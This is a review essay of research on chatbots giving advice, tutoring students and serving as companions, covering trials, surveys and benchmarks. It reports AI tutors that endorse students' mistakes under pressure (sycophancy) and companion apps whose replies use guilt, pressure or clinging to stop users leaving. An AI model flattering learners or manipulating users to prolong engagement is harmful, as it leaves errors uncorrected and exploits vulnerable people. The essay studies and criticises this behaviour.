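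Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the long-break group than in the one-day group, which is half of what researchers usually call a small effect. People on the long break also met more people in person (0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (0.10), but did not work detectably more or less. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Emotional state and general well-being did not change detectably at either point.

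For 84.4% of participants, productivity was the most frequent reason for using ChatGPT, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The result still matters for advice, because asking someone for help is a way of having contact with them. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked a chatbot. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a job offer may not ring her sister, and however good the answer is, she misses the rest of that conversation. The three-week sycophancy trial also found a change in people's social lives, but the cause there was how the chatbot talked, whereas here people may simply have had one less reason to talk to each other.

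However, only 7.7% of the long-break group's written comments explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and 42.3% described little or no change in their social lives. Other comments mentioned more free time or less time on devices, so giving up another online habit might have had a similar effect.

Uneven dropout could also have distorted the result. At the end of the two weeks, 85.9% of the long-break group completed the survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group, probably because a full two-week break earned a bonus of $80 and a one-day break $5.71. The benefit of the long break would look too large if people whose social lives had improved were especially likely to leave the one-day group, and too small if the loneliest were. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the data to allow for dropout, but reweighting can correct only for differences they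 had measured.

Participants also knew which group they were in, and they reported their own loneliness and social contact. People who have just given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel closer to others and answer accordingly. If they had been giving hopeful answers in general, they would probably have reported a better emotional state too, but people who guessed that the study was about social life might have exaggerated only their social improvement. The effect is so small that even a slight bias of this kind could account for much of it.

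### Does advice help because people value it?

For some practical questions, there is good reason to set these doubts aside, because chatbot advice is free or cheap, nobody has to ask for it, and people would not keep coming back if it didn't help. Someone who asks how to word a complaint to a landlord, for example, soon learns whether the letter worked, and will stop asking if the letters keep failing.

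Users' approval is much weaker evidence that advice helped when the advice is about relationships or large decisions, because people judge it long before they know the result. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs or take over their moral judgements and personal decisions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given during a conversation can't reflect such later regret. The ratings also come only from people who chose to give feedback,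 and a warning sign in a conversation does not mean that it harmed anyone.

When users judge a chatbot, they may also overlook what they give up by using it, such as a phone call they would have made to a friend. People can also value a chatbot without finding it a great sacrifice to lose it. Everyone in the deactivation experiment had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, although the researchers recruited only people willing to do so.

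None of this shows that the advice is useless. The British trial gave people one short conversation and measured their general well-being, which a single session with a human counsellor might not have changed either. The advice may also help people with nobody else to ask more than it helps the average participant. In a better test, researchers would recruit people with the same specific problem, such as poor sleep, give some a chatbot, some a nurse and some nothing, and compare their sleep a month later.

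## Chatbots as tutors, and the choice between answering and teaching

A chatbot's help with schoolwork is easier to assess than its help with most personal problems, because the student can take a test without the chatbot. Students often want the answer, a good mark or just to stop being stuck, but to learn they usually have to keep trying for a while and find out what they got wrong. A chatbot that does what they ask may therefore please them but teach them little. It can't simply refuse to give answers either, because some users, such as a parent checking a child's homework, need only the solution, and the parent's question may look exactly like the child's.

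### One equation, two replies

Suppose a 13-year-old has to solve 2(x + 3) = 14. She writes 2x + 3 = 14, gets x = 5.5 and asks a chatbot if that is right. She has doubled the x but forgotten to double the 3.

A helpful assistant might reply that x = 4, because 2x + 6 = 14 and so 2x = 8. This explanation is correct and clear, and the student gets the mark by copying it out, but she may make the same mistake in the next exercise.

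A good tutor would start by diagnosing the error. Her working shows it here, but if she had sent only "5.5", the tutor would have to ask how she got it. The tutor then gives a hint that leaves the work to her, such as suggesting she put 5.5 back into the original equation. She finds that 2 × 8.5 is 17, not 14. Now the tutor has to wait, so a chatbot should end its message there instead of going on to the solution. If she works out that the 3 needs doubling too, the tutor checks her understanding with a new problem, such as 3(x − 2) = 12. The right answer is 6. If she gets 4⅔, she is still multiplying only the first term, and the tutor should correct her plainly.

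An assistant can spoil this at any point by adding the solution after the hint, accepting "oh, I get it" as proof that she understands, or backing down when she insists that her teacher does it the way she did.

### Tutors under pressure from students

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests published in March, measures how often language models make such mistakes in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It divides 11 kinds of harm into 48 narrower risks. The harms include doing the student's thinking, discouraging students from checking their own work, and teaching false facts. The tests consist of 3,135 single exchanges and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns. In a typical conversation, the student begins by asking for an explanation and ends by demanding the answer. Three other models judged the replies by majority vote.

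"Pedagogical" failures rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in conversations, but only for one of the 11 kinds of harm, an unhealthy relationship with the tutor. This includes trusting it too much, depending on it and becoming emotionally attached to it. The average rate across all 11 rose by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject. False or misleading content fell from 60.5% to 11.9%.

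Ten of the 11 models were older open ones, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The other, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, did much better than most of them in single exchanges but lost that advantage in longer ones. In physics, its average rate across the 11 kinds of harm rose from 34% to 74%.

These rates are weak evidence of how chatbots behave in ordinary homework sessions, because the researchers wrote the student's messages to provoke bad tutoring and discarded those that seemed harmless. They also wrote each conversation's student messages in advance, so the student keeps asking for the answer even after a good hint that might have led a real student to stop. The single exchanges and the conversations used different questions, so some of the rise between them may come from stronger pressure in the conversations rather than from their length.

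*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, May 2026) focuses on the moment when a student disputes a correction. It defines a tutor as sycophantic if it has reason to correct a false claim but endorses the mistake, or becomes vague about it, once the student pushes for agreement. If the girl says that, according to her notes, she should multiply only the first term, a tutor can sympathise and still ask her to test 5.5, but telling her that both methods are fine would be sycophantic.

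The dataset contains 360 constructed misconceptions in six subjects, each presented with three kinds of pressure and three levels of student confidence. The table shows how often two models gave in to the pressure in the 2,268 cases set aside for the final test.

| What the student does | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Defends the mistake with an advanced idea that doesn't apply, such as relativity in a basic mechanics lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |
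| Says that notes or a teacher support it | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asks not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All cases | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The models have almost the same overall rates but different weaknesses. Most of GPT-5.2's failures come from deference and kindness, so training it to resist clever-sounding arguments would not address them. How confident the student sounded had little effect on GPT-5.2.

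The true rates may be higher. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also served as the judges, and GPT-5.2 marked none of its own replies as sycophantic. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 cases where the judges disagreed and found sycophancy in 520. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found 10 to be sycophantic. If that share held for all such replies, the overall rate would be above 20%.

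One objection is that blunt correction can discourage a struggling student, so a tutor may be right to soften it. Kasneci and Kasneci accept this, so they count only replies that leave the mistake uncorrected. They did not measure whether students learn less from a tutor that leaves their mistakes uncorrected. Newer models have since replaced the two they tested.

### The Turkish trial

The best-known evidence on learning comes from an experiment with GPT-4 in the autumn of 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school one of two chatbots, or no chatbot, during maths practice. One chatbot worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while the other had input from teachers and instructions to give hints rather than answers. The trial ran for four 90-minute sessions in about 50 classrooms, according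 to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*.

Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, and students with the guarded tutor did 127% better. All three groups then took an exam without AI. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that the plain group's grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had a chatbot, while the guarded group scored about the same as those students. The guardrails prevented most of the harm, but the gain in practice did not carry over to the exam. Students who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

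### LearnLM in British classrooms

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a model that Google trained specifically for teaching. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, whose maths platform is used in British schools, ran the trial in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools. Pupils in one group received a prewritten hint when they got a question wrong. Pupils in the other group chatted with a tutor, and each session was randomly assigned either to a human tutor or to LearnLM, which drafted messages for a human to approve.

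| Help after a wrong answer | Right on second try | Right on first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors on the next topic could be due to chance, because the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4. The evidence for its lead over the prewritten hints is much stronger. The next topic came soon afterwards, so the result does not measure what pupils remembered weeks later.

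The trial also doesn't show how LearnLM would do on its own. The supervisors approved 76.4% of its drafts with no more than a character or two changed, and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. They most often edited drafts to change the pace (44.3% of edits), because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. Some pupils had already found the answer and wanted to move on. A tutor can thus also fail by withholding so much that the pupil gives up.

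### Trials from 2026

Five newer randomised trials give mixed results. Two took place in schools. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) tested Gemini's Guided Learning study mode in Sierra Leone, and *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested Medly, an AI science tutor, in England.

The other studies looked at less restricted use. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, let undergraduates use ChatGPT as they liked while they studied a new topic and wrote an essay. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) gave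 half the students in a course on mathematical proofs early access to an AI support system.

| Trial | Learners | Effect on test scores, in standard deviations | When they took the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,763 pupils enrolled | +0.26 | End of an eight-week programme |
| Harrison and colleagues | 929 pupils, of whom 644 finished | +0.33 | After four weeks |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | +0.28, then +0.21 | Straight afterwards, then a week later |
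| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults | −0.20 | Straight afterwards |
| *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* | 153 students | No detectable difference | Next midterm exam |

The undergraduates' gain is the only one in the table that researchers measured again later, and they waited only a week. These trials therefore don't show whether AI tutoring leaves pupils ahead a term later.

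The two school trials are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of the AI. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned the lessons, pupils worked in pairs on tablets or computers, and the class discussed the material afterwards. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the devices or the pair work. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who were already good at maths gained more. The reported pattern implies a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil one standard deviation above the average and about 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below it.

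In the English trial, nearly a third of the pupils did not take the final test (33.2% of the comparison group and 27.7% of the Medly group). If weaker pupils were more likely to leave the Medly group, its advantage would look larger than it was. But the comparison was demanding, because the other pupils spent the same time revising, some with other digital platforms.

The ChatGPT and GPT-5 results probably differ because the AI replaced different activities. People get better at fractions by doing them, so users lost some practice each time GPT-5 supplied an answer. The undergraduates were reading about unfamiliar subjects such as gene editing, where a clear explanation leaves more time for reading. Those allowed to use ChatGPT spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching.

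### Does it matter how students use the chatbot?

In the fractions experiment, 61% of people with access to GPT-5 said they used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the test problems without AI, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 77% for those who never had access to it. They also skipped more problems, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a loss of persistence. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

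Contractor and Reyes found a similar pattern. Students who used ChatGPT mainly for explanations kept most of their lead after a week, while those who had it write for them lost theirs. Only 9% of the AI users, or about seven people, were in the second group.

Experiments that randomly assign learners to different ways of using the same AI are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes identified six. In four, including the Turkish trial, steering people towards working with the AI rather than letting it do the work raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, a structured tutor led to no more knowledge than ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice on good use led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam scores. Teaching instead of answering therefore usually helps, but asking students to use the AI well is a weak way to achieve it.

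Experiments also last for hours or weeks, while pupils can use chatbots for years. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary school students in a Chinese county for up to 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Within six months, their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20% relative to those of students who never adopted AI. About four fifths of AI users finished their homework so quickly, and with such good marks, that the AI had probably done it for them. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam scores to them.

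The 20% fall equals 1.4 standard deviations, far more than in any of the trials, which is a reason for caution. Nobody assigned these students to use AI. A student who is losing interest in school may start using AI and do worse in exams for the same reason, and the lower scores would then look like an effect of AI. Students also had to report when they had first used it, sometimes years later. The study is good evidence that homework marks no longer show what students know, but weaker evidence of how much AI has harmed their learning.

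### Study modes and the way out of them

Several assistants now have a mode meant for learning, including Gemini's Guided Learning, ChatGPT's study mode and Claude's learning mode. Guided Learning asks open questions and breaks problems into steps, according to *Google and Fab AI Demonstrate AI's Impact on Math Education*. In Sierra Leone, 76.4% of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions and only 2.1% gave direct solutions.

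Students can easily avoid a tutoring mode that asks questions instead of giving answers, because the ordinary assistant is still available. A student who is tired of questions can paste the same problem into a normal chat and get the solution in seconds, so the mode protects only students who choose to keep using it.

People seem much less likely to use a chatbot mainly for direct answers when a teacher is in the room. Pupils in Sierra Leone did so in 5% of their conversations, whereas most people in the fractions experiment, who worked alone online, used the AI to get direct answers. The tasks and people were very different, so supervision can't explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that the good results from classrooms may not carry over to homework.

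A school could give pupils access only to a guarded tutor, but it can't control what they have on their phones. It has more control over what counts towards a grade. If a short test in class counts and homework doesn't, a pupil has less to gain from copying and more reason to stay in the study mode. The case for letting users leave the study mode is stronger for adults who study by choice, since they can judge when an answer is worth more to them than the practice.

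### When a pupil confides in a tutoring tool

A boy stuck on his maths homework might tell a tutoring chatbot that he can't concentrate because his father hits him. He may find this more private than talking to a teacher. But the school has a duty to protect him, and in many countries teachers must report signs that a child is in danger. The violence may continue if nobody at the school finds out, but if the chatbot alerts the school without telling him, he may feel betrayed and confide in no one next time.

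A school that monitors a chatbot can't honestly let pupils believe it is private. Before pupils start, the school could tell them who can read their messages and what staff will have to act on, and it could have the chatbot repeat this when a pupil begins to disclose something serious. Some pupils would then say less, which is a loss. But pupils could decide what to share knowing who might read it, and those who continued would be asking people who could help.

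Whether an adult finds out about a pupil's disclosure also depends on how the tool works. In the LearnLM trial, a qualified teacher supervised each conversation and could have responded at once. In Sierra Leone, Google removed identifying details from the conversations before analysing them. This protected pupils' privacy, but a researcher who found a disclosure could not have told from the transcript who wrote it. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes a middle course, an AI mentor for disadvantaged students with rules on safety and on when to bring in a person.

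Automatic alerts would reach staff faster, but some would be false. Pupils had 7,421 conversations with Gemini in the Sierra Leone trial. If a detector had wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would have raised about 74 false alarms, or about six for each of the 12 schools. That is few enough for a trained member of staff to read each flagged conversation before anyone approaches the pupil or phones home, a check that matters most when the danger is at home.

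## Chatbots as companions, and users' ties with other people

Companion chatbots are meant for users to confide in, unlike tutoring chatbots, though pupils may confide in those too. A companion chatbot can comfort someone who has nobody to talk to, but it can also take up evenings that the person might have spent with other people.

### What makes a chatbot a companion

Memory lets a companion ask on Tuesday how Monday's job interview went. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the app Chai cut the visible chat history to the latest 14 days, users objected because they went back to older conversations to continue them. A companion also has a persona, with a name, a manner and often a life story, and it is available at any hour.

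A companion chatbot also responds warmly to whatever the user discloses. A friend who hears about an affair may be shocked or hurt, whereas a chatbot will usually validate the user's feelings. It may even seem to confide in return, although it has no personal life to disclose. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, found that in typed conversations GPT-4o produced about as many personal disclosures as its users did.

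These features can make a chatbot feel close. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a survey in which users of the companion app Replika rated their companion as closer than anyone they knew except a close family member. In a similar survey, ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. Even so, *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) reports that three quarters of 467 people who used AI socially named an assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their companion.

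Suppose a man whose marriage has just ended talks to a companion chatbot every night, and his brother has invited him to stay for the weekend. The conversations comfort him. They also earn the company money, because companion apps rely on subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, which all tend to grow with use. A caring chatbot might comfort him and also ask whether he has answered his brother. A company that judged its product by time spent would have little reason to train its model to ask that question.

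### Messages that discourage leaving

The company's interest and the user's wishes conflict most openly when the user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond to a farewell. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times on each app and checked whether the replies used guilt, pressure, teasing hints or descriptions of physically restraining the user.

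Such tactics appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. None appeared on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

The audit doesn't show that anyone at these companies wrote the messages or asked for them. A model trained on romantic fiction may write clingy replies to a user who is leaving, even without instructions to do so, and preference training could reinforce the habit if users tend to respond. Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can avoid such messages.

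De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on users by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built on GPT-4 and then send a farewell. Participants could stop or keep chatting after reading the chatbot's reply.

| Reply to the farewell | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Has one more thing to say first | 3.60 | 98 |
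| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claims to exist only for the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 |

The paper's claim that manipulation can raise engagement "by up to 14x" is based on the number of messages. The longest average delay in leaving was just over a minute and a half. Many of the extra messages were attempts to leave. About three quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they were going, often politely. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but enjoyment did not.

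In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid such language. They have less reason to stop a chatbot from hinting that it has one more thing to say, a tactic that kept people chatting longest and drew a negative reaction from only 4% of those who replied to it.

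De Freitas argues that a companion's pleas also appeal to people's urge to care for someone in distress, so that leaving feels like abandonment. The experiment offers little support for this. Guilt explained none of the extra engagement, and the least effective tactic was a plea in which the chatbot claimed to exist only for the user. However, participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes. De Freitas predicts a stronger effect on users who are already attached, but nobody has tested this yet.

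### Dependence, attachment and heavy use

Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort so much that the user finds it hard to give up, or that it crowds out other support. Heavy use refers only to the amount of time spent with the chatbot. Someone who practises Spanish with a chatbot for two hours a day may be a heavy user without missing it on holiday.

Dependence is harder to tell from attachment. De Freitas uses four signs from attachment theory, which explains how people draw security from those close to them. An attached person wants to stay near someone, is distressed when they are apart, turns to them for comfort and gains from them the confidence to do other things. A widower who says good morning to his Replika and then goes to his bowls club shows that confidence. If he stops going to the club because he can't bear to be away from the app, he has become dependent.

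Fang and colleagues measure dependence with questions about needing the chatbot and about distress when separated from it. Distress at separation is also a sign of ordinary attachment, so a high score could reflect either dependence or attachment. Few people in the study scored high, though, and the average after a week of use was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### What the trials found

Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to typing, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

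In the March 2025 text of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But that analysis adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, and the voices had led people to talk for longer. Someone who types for six minutes a day is keener than the average typist, but six minutes is ordinary for a voice user, so the adjustment could create a difference between the groups. In another version of the abstract, they report no significant effect of either the type of chatbot or the topic.

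Both versions report that people who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent. The trial didn't randomly assign them to use it more, so it can't show whether the extra use caused these differences. It also had no group without a chatbot. Its participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, while the social users in Sahandi and Banks's sample averaged about 47 minutes a day (5.5 hours a week).

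In the trial reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the few people who used ChatGPT far more than the study required were more likely to report lower emotional well-being than they had at the start. The paper warns that an average across all users could hide harm confined to such a small group.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 American adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, they found no difference between the groups in loneliness or social health, which includes a sense of belonging and satisfaction with time spent with others.

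The trial had about 78 people in each group, so it would often have missed an effect smaller than a d of about 0.45. Its results make a large effect in either direction unlikely, but are compatible with the small effects that other studies suggest. The Replika group did report a stronger wish for company or support after one and two weeks, though not after three. Chatting with Replika might have made company more appealing, or it might have left people unsatisfied.

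People who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had done more for their relationships, but their scores on the social health questionnaire had not improved correspondingly. A user's report that a companion chatbot has improved their social life is therefore weak evidence that it has.

The clearest result comes from researchers at the University of British Columbia, who assigned 296 first-term students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI friend or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% in that group and by about 2% in each of the others, and that the chatbot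 ran on a small model, GPT-4o mini.

De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both could have widened the gap. But the chance to meet in person is part of what a fellow student offers. A partner who lives in the next building can introduce someone to other people, which a better memory would not enable a chatbot to do.

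### Relief that doesn't build up

Companion chatbots make people feel less lonely for a while. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants' loneliness averaged 36.6 points before a daily chat and about 7.6 points lower afterwards, a bigger drop than they had expected. De Freitas, who worked on the study, says the chats relieved loneliness as much as talking to a human stranger did, mainly because people felt heard.

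The relief did not build up from one session to the next. Loneliness fell gradually over the week, but it fell in the comparison group too, perhaps because the researchers' daily questions also made people feel cared for.

This fits the results of the longer trials. Asking people how lonely they feel just after a chat measures short-term relief, while a questionnaire three weeks later measures whether they have become less lonely overall. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night may sleep better for it and be just as lonely at the end of the month. The nightly relief could still be worth having, provided it does not keep the user from forming lasting relationships.

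### Following users for a year

Trials rarely last more than a few weeks, so evidence about longer use comes from surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) reports on 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, 439 of whom answered a second survey about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at first were more likely to be using them for companionship a year later. Those who were still deeply engaged had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person.

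The links between chatbot use, time with others and well-being are weak. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Each extra standard deviation of time with others was associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two figures gives the part of the link between use and lower well-being that is explained by less time with others, about 0.02 standard deviations. According to the abstract, reduced contact mainly explains the lower well-being, but the remaining link was estimated at 0.06, three times as large. This remaining link was not statistically significant, but that does not mean it is zero.

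Reverse causation is a more serious problem, because someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and then use a chatbot to fill the time. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for well-being a year earlier, but they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether that time had fallen, or whether any drop came before or after chatbot use grew.

The survey also lost 63% of its participants. Almost all of the dropouts, about 704 of 743 by the paper's percentages, had stopped using the recruitment website and could not be contacted, which means that few people refused a second survey. Those who returned had started out with lower well-being and had used chatbots less intensively than those who did not. This dropout could make companions look worse than they are if contented heavy users were especially likely to leave, or better if heavy users in trouble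 were. The researchers' statistical correction for dropout may not have removed all of this bias.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, come closer to separating the effect of chatbot use on loneliness from the effect of loneliness on chatbot use. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Repeated surveys let researchers test whether a rise in chatbot use in March precedes more loneliness in July, and whether a rise in loneliness precedes more chatbot use over the same months.

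People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots socially more often four months later, and more frequent use also tended to precede more isolation. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and about equal in size. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still preceded chatbot use, but chatbot use did not precede further disconnection.

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is firmer than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, which rests on a single question about isolation. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory. Something else, such as a new job with night shifts, could also increase both loneliness and chatbot use. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the researchers accounted for some major events, including breakups and moves, and that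 only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

In an experiment, ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely. This is consistent with the surveys, but few of the participants used it mainly for company.

Sahandi and Banks's study of November 2026 helps to explain why users and researchers may disagree about companions. It grouped survey respondents with similar answers into five profiles, from those who treated the AI as a useful object to those who felt intimately bonded with it. People with closer bonds said the AI did more to meet their need to feel cared for and connected. This finding is nearly circular, because people who call a relationship close will usually say that it makes them feel close to someone. General loneliness differed only slightly between the profiles, which suggests that the feeling of connection does not extend to the rest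 of users' lives, though a single survey can't show how lonely they would have been without the AI. Many of the closest users did not believe that the AI had a mind, so telling them that it has none would probably not end the attachment.

### The case for isolated people

Most of these comparisons suit people who have other company available. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, about six in ten participants were married, dating or living with a partner. A housebound woman of 80 whose friends have died does not have the option of being paired with a fellow student, and for her a chatbot companion may take the place of an evening of television. Relief that lasts only until bedtime each day may be a large improvement for her, even if a questionnaire about her life in general would not show it.

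Some longer studies of people who were lonely or at risk of loneliness also found benefits. Chinese students with severe loneliness were less lonely after one, three and five months of using Replika (Hedrih, 2025, *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*). De Freitas describes a six-week study in which college students assigned a wellness companion became less lonely than those not assigned one, and felt more connected to their university.

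A companion chatbot can also help someone talk to other people. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that some of the 18 users interviewed had rehearsed difficult conversations with a chatbot before having them in person, for instance with a supervisor at work. The same project found more signs of loneliness and depression in Replika users' Reddit posts than in those of similar people, according to HIIT's version of the announcement. Both findings could apply to the same person, who might finally have the difficult conversation and still be unhappier than before.

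The usual argument that isolated people are the most likely to become dependent on a companion, because they have no other company, is a good reason to watch over them but a poor one for taking the companion away. A chatbot can't displace friends they don't have. It could weaken their wish to find some, but there is no sign of this in the trials yet. Replika users' wish for company rose for a time and did not fall below that of the people playing word games. The British Columbia result shows that a very cheap human alternative can work better. A university or town that can match lonely people with one another has reason to do that first, and to treat chatbots as an option for the people and hours that such a scheme can't cover.

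### When a companion changes or closes

Someone who depends on a companion chatbot also depends on the company that runs it. In September 2026, Do and colleagues catalogued 30 times between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company disrupted its users' relationships with an AI.

| What the company did | Occasions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew a companion, model or whole service | 11 | Soulmate closed |
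| Limited how much users could chat or keep | 7 | Chai hid messages older than 14 days |
| Narrowed what users could talk about | 5 | ChatGPT moved some emotional conversations to other models |
| Changed the underlying model | 4 | Character.AI's new model altered how characters behaved |
| Closed one way of reaching the companion | 2 | SpicyChat left Apple's App Store |
| Removed a feature | 1 | Replika ended erotic roleplay |

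Users had adequate warning on only 10 of the 30 occasions. On 8 occasions, the company provided practical help, such as a way to export conversations. Soulmate gave about a week's notice and no such help.

Do and colleagues then examined 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from forums about the affected products, covering 19 of the disruptions. They used programs to detect expressions of distress and compared the two weeks after each disruption with the 90 days before. The odds that a post expressed anxiety immediately rose by about 10%, and the odds of suicidal expression by 11.5%. If 2% of posts had contained suicidal expression before, about 2.2% would afterwards. The rise in suicidal expression is less certain than the rise in anxiety, because its 95% interval includes the possibility of no change.

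The increases were larger when users lost something that had sustained the relationship. Loneliness also rose more when companies gave no practical help, with odds 49% higher than when they helped. This is a reason to offer export tools and temporary access to old models, although the estimates are imprecise because they are based on 19 events.

The study probably overstates how upsetting an ordinary change is. The researchers included a change only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly, or if users had lost a companion altogether. Distressed people may also post more after a change while contented ones stay silent, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody felt worse. A program that looks for certain words could also mistake grief over a chatbot for a sign of wider despair.

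Still, the grief seems real. De Freitas reports that Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology they were asked about. The loss of a pet was the only one they expected to mourn more.

Companies can't avoid this problem just by putting safety first, because safety or legal compliance was a reason for half of the disruptions, including Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for under-18s. A restriction may protect many users and still hurt those who rely on what it removes. Unless the danger is too urgent to wait, warning users beforehand and giving them practical help would reduce that harm while keeping the protection.

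### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of young users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Creditors could then hope to sell its users' conversations. The attorneys general of 42 states objected, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

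In early December a buyer won Character.ai at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, which a court must still approve. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that the service will keep running and that user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

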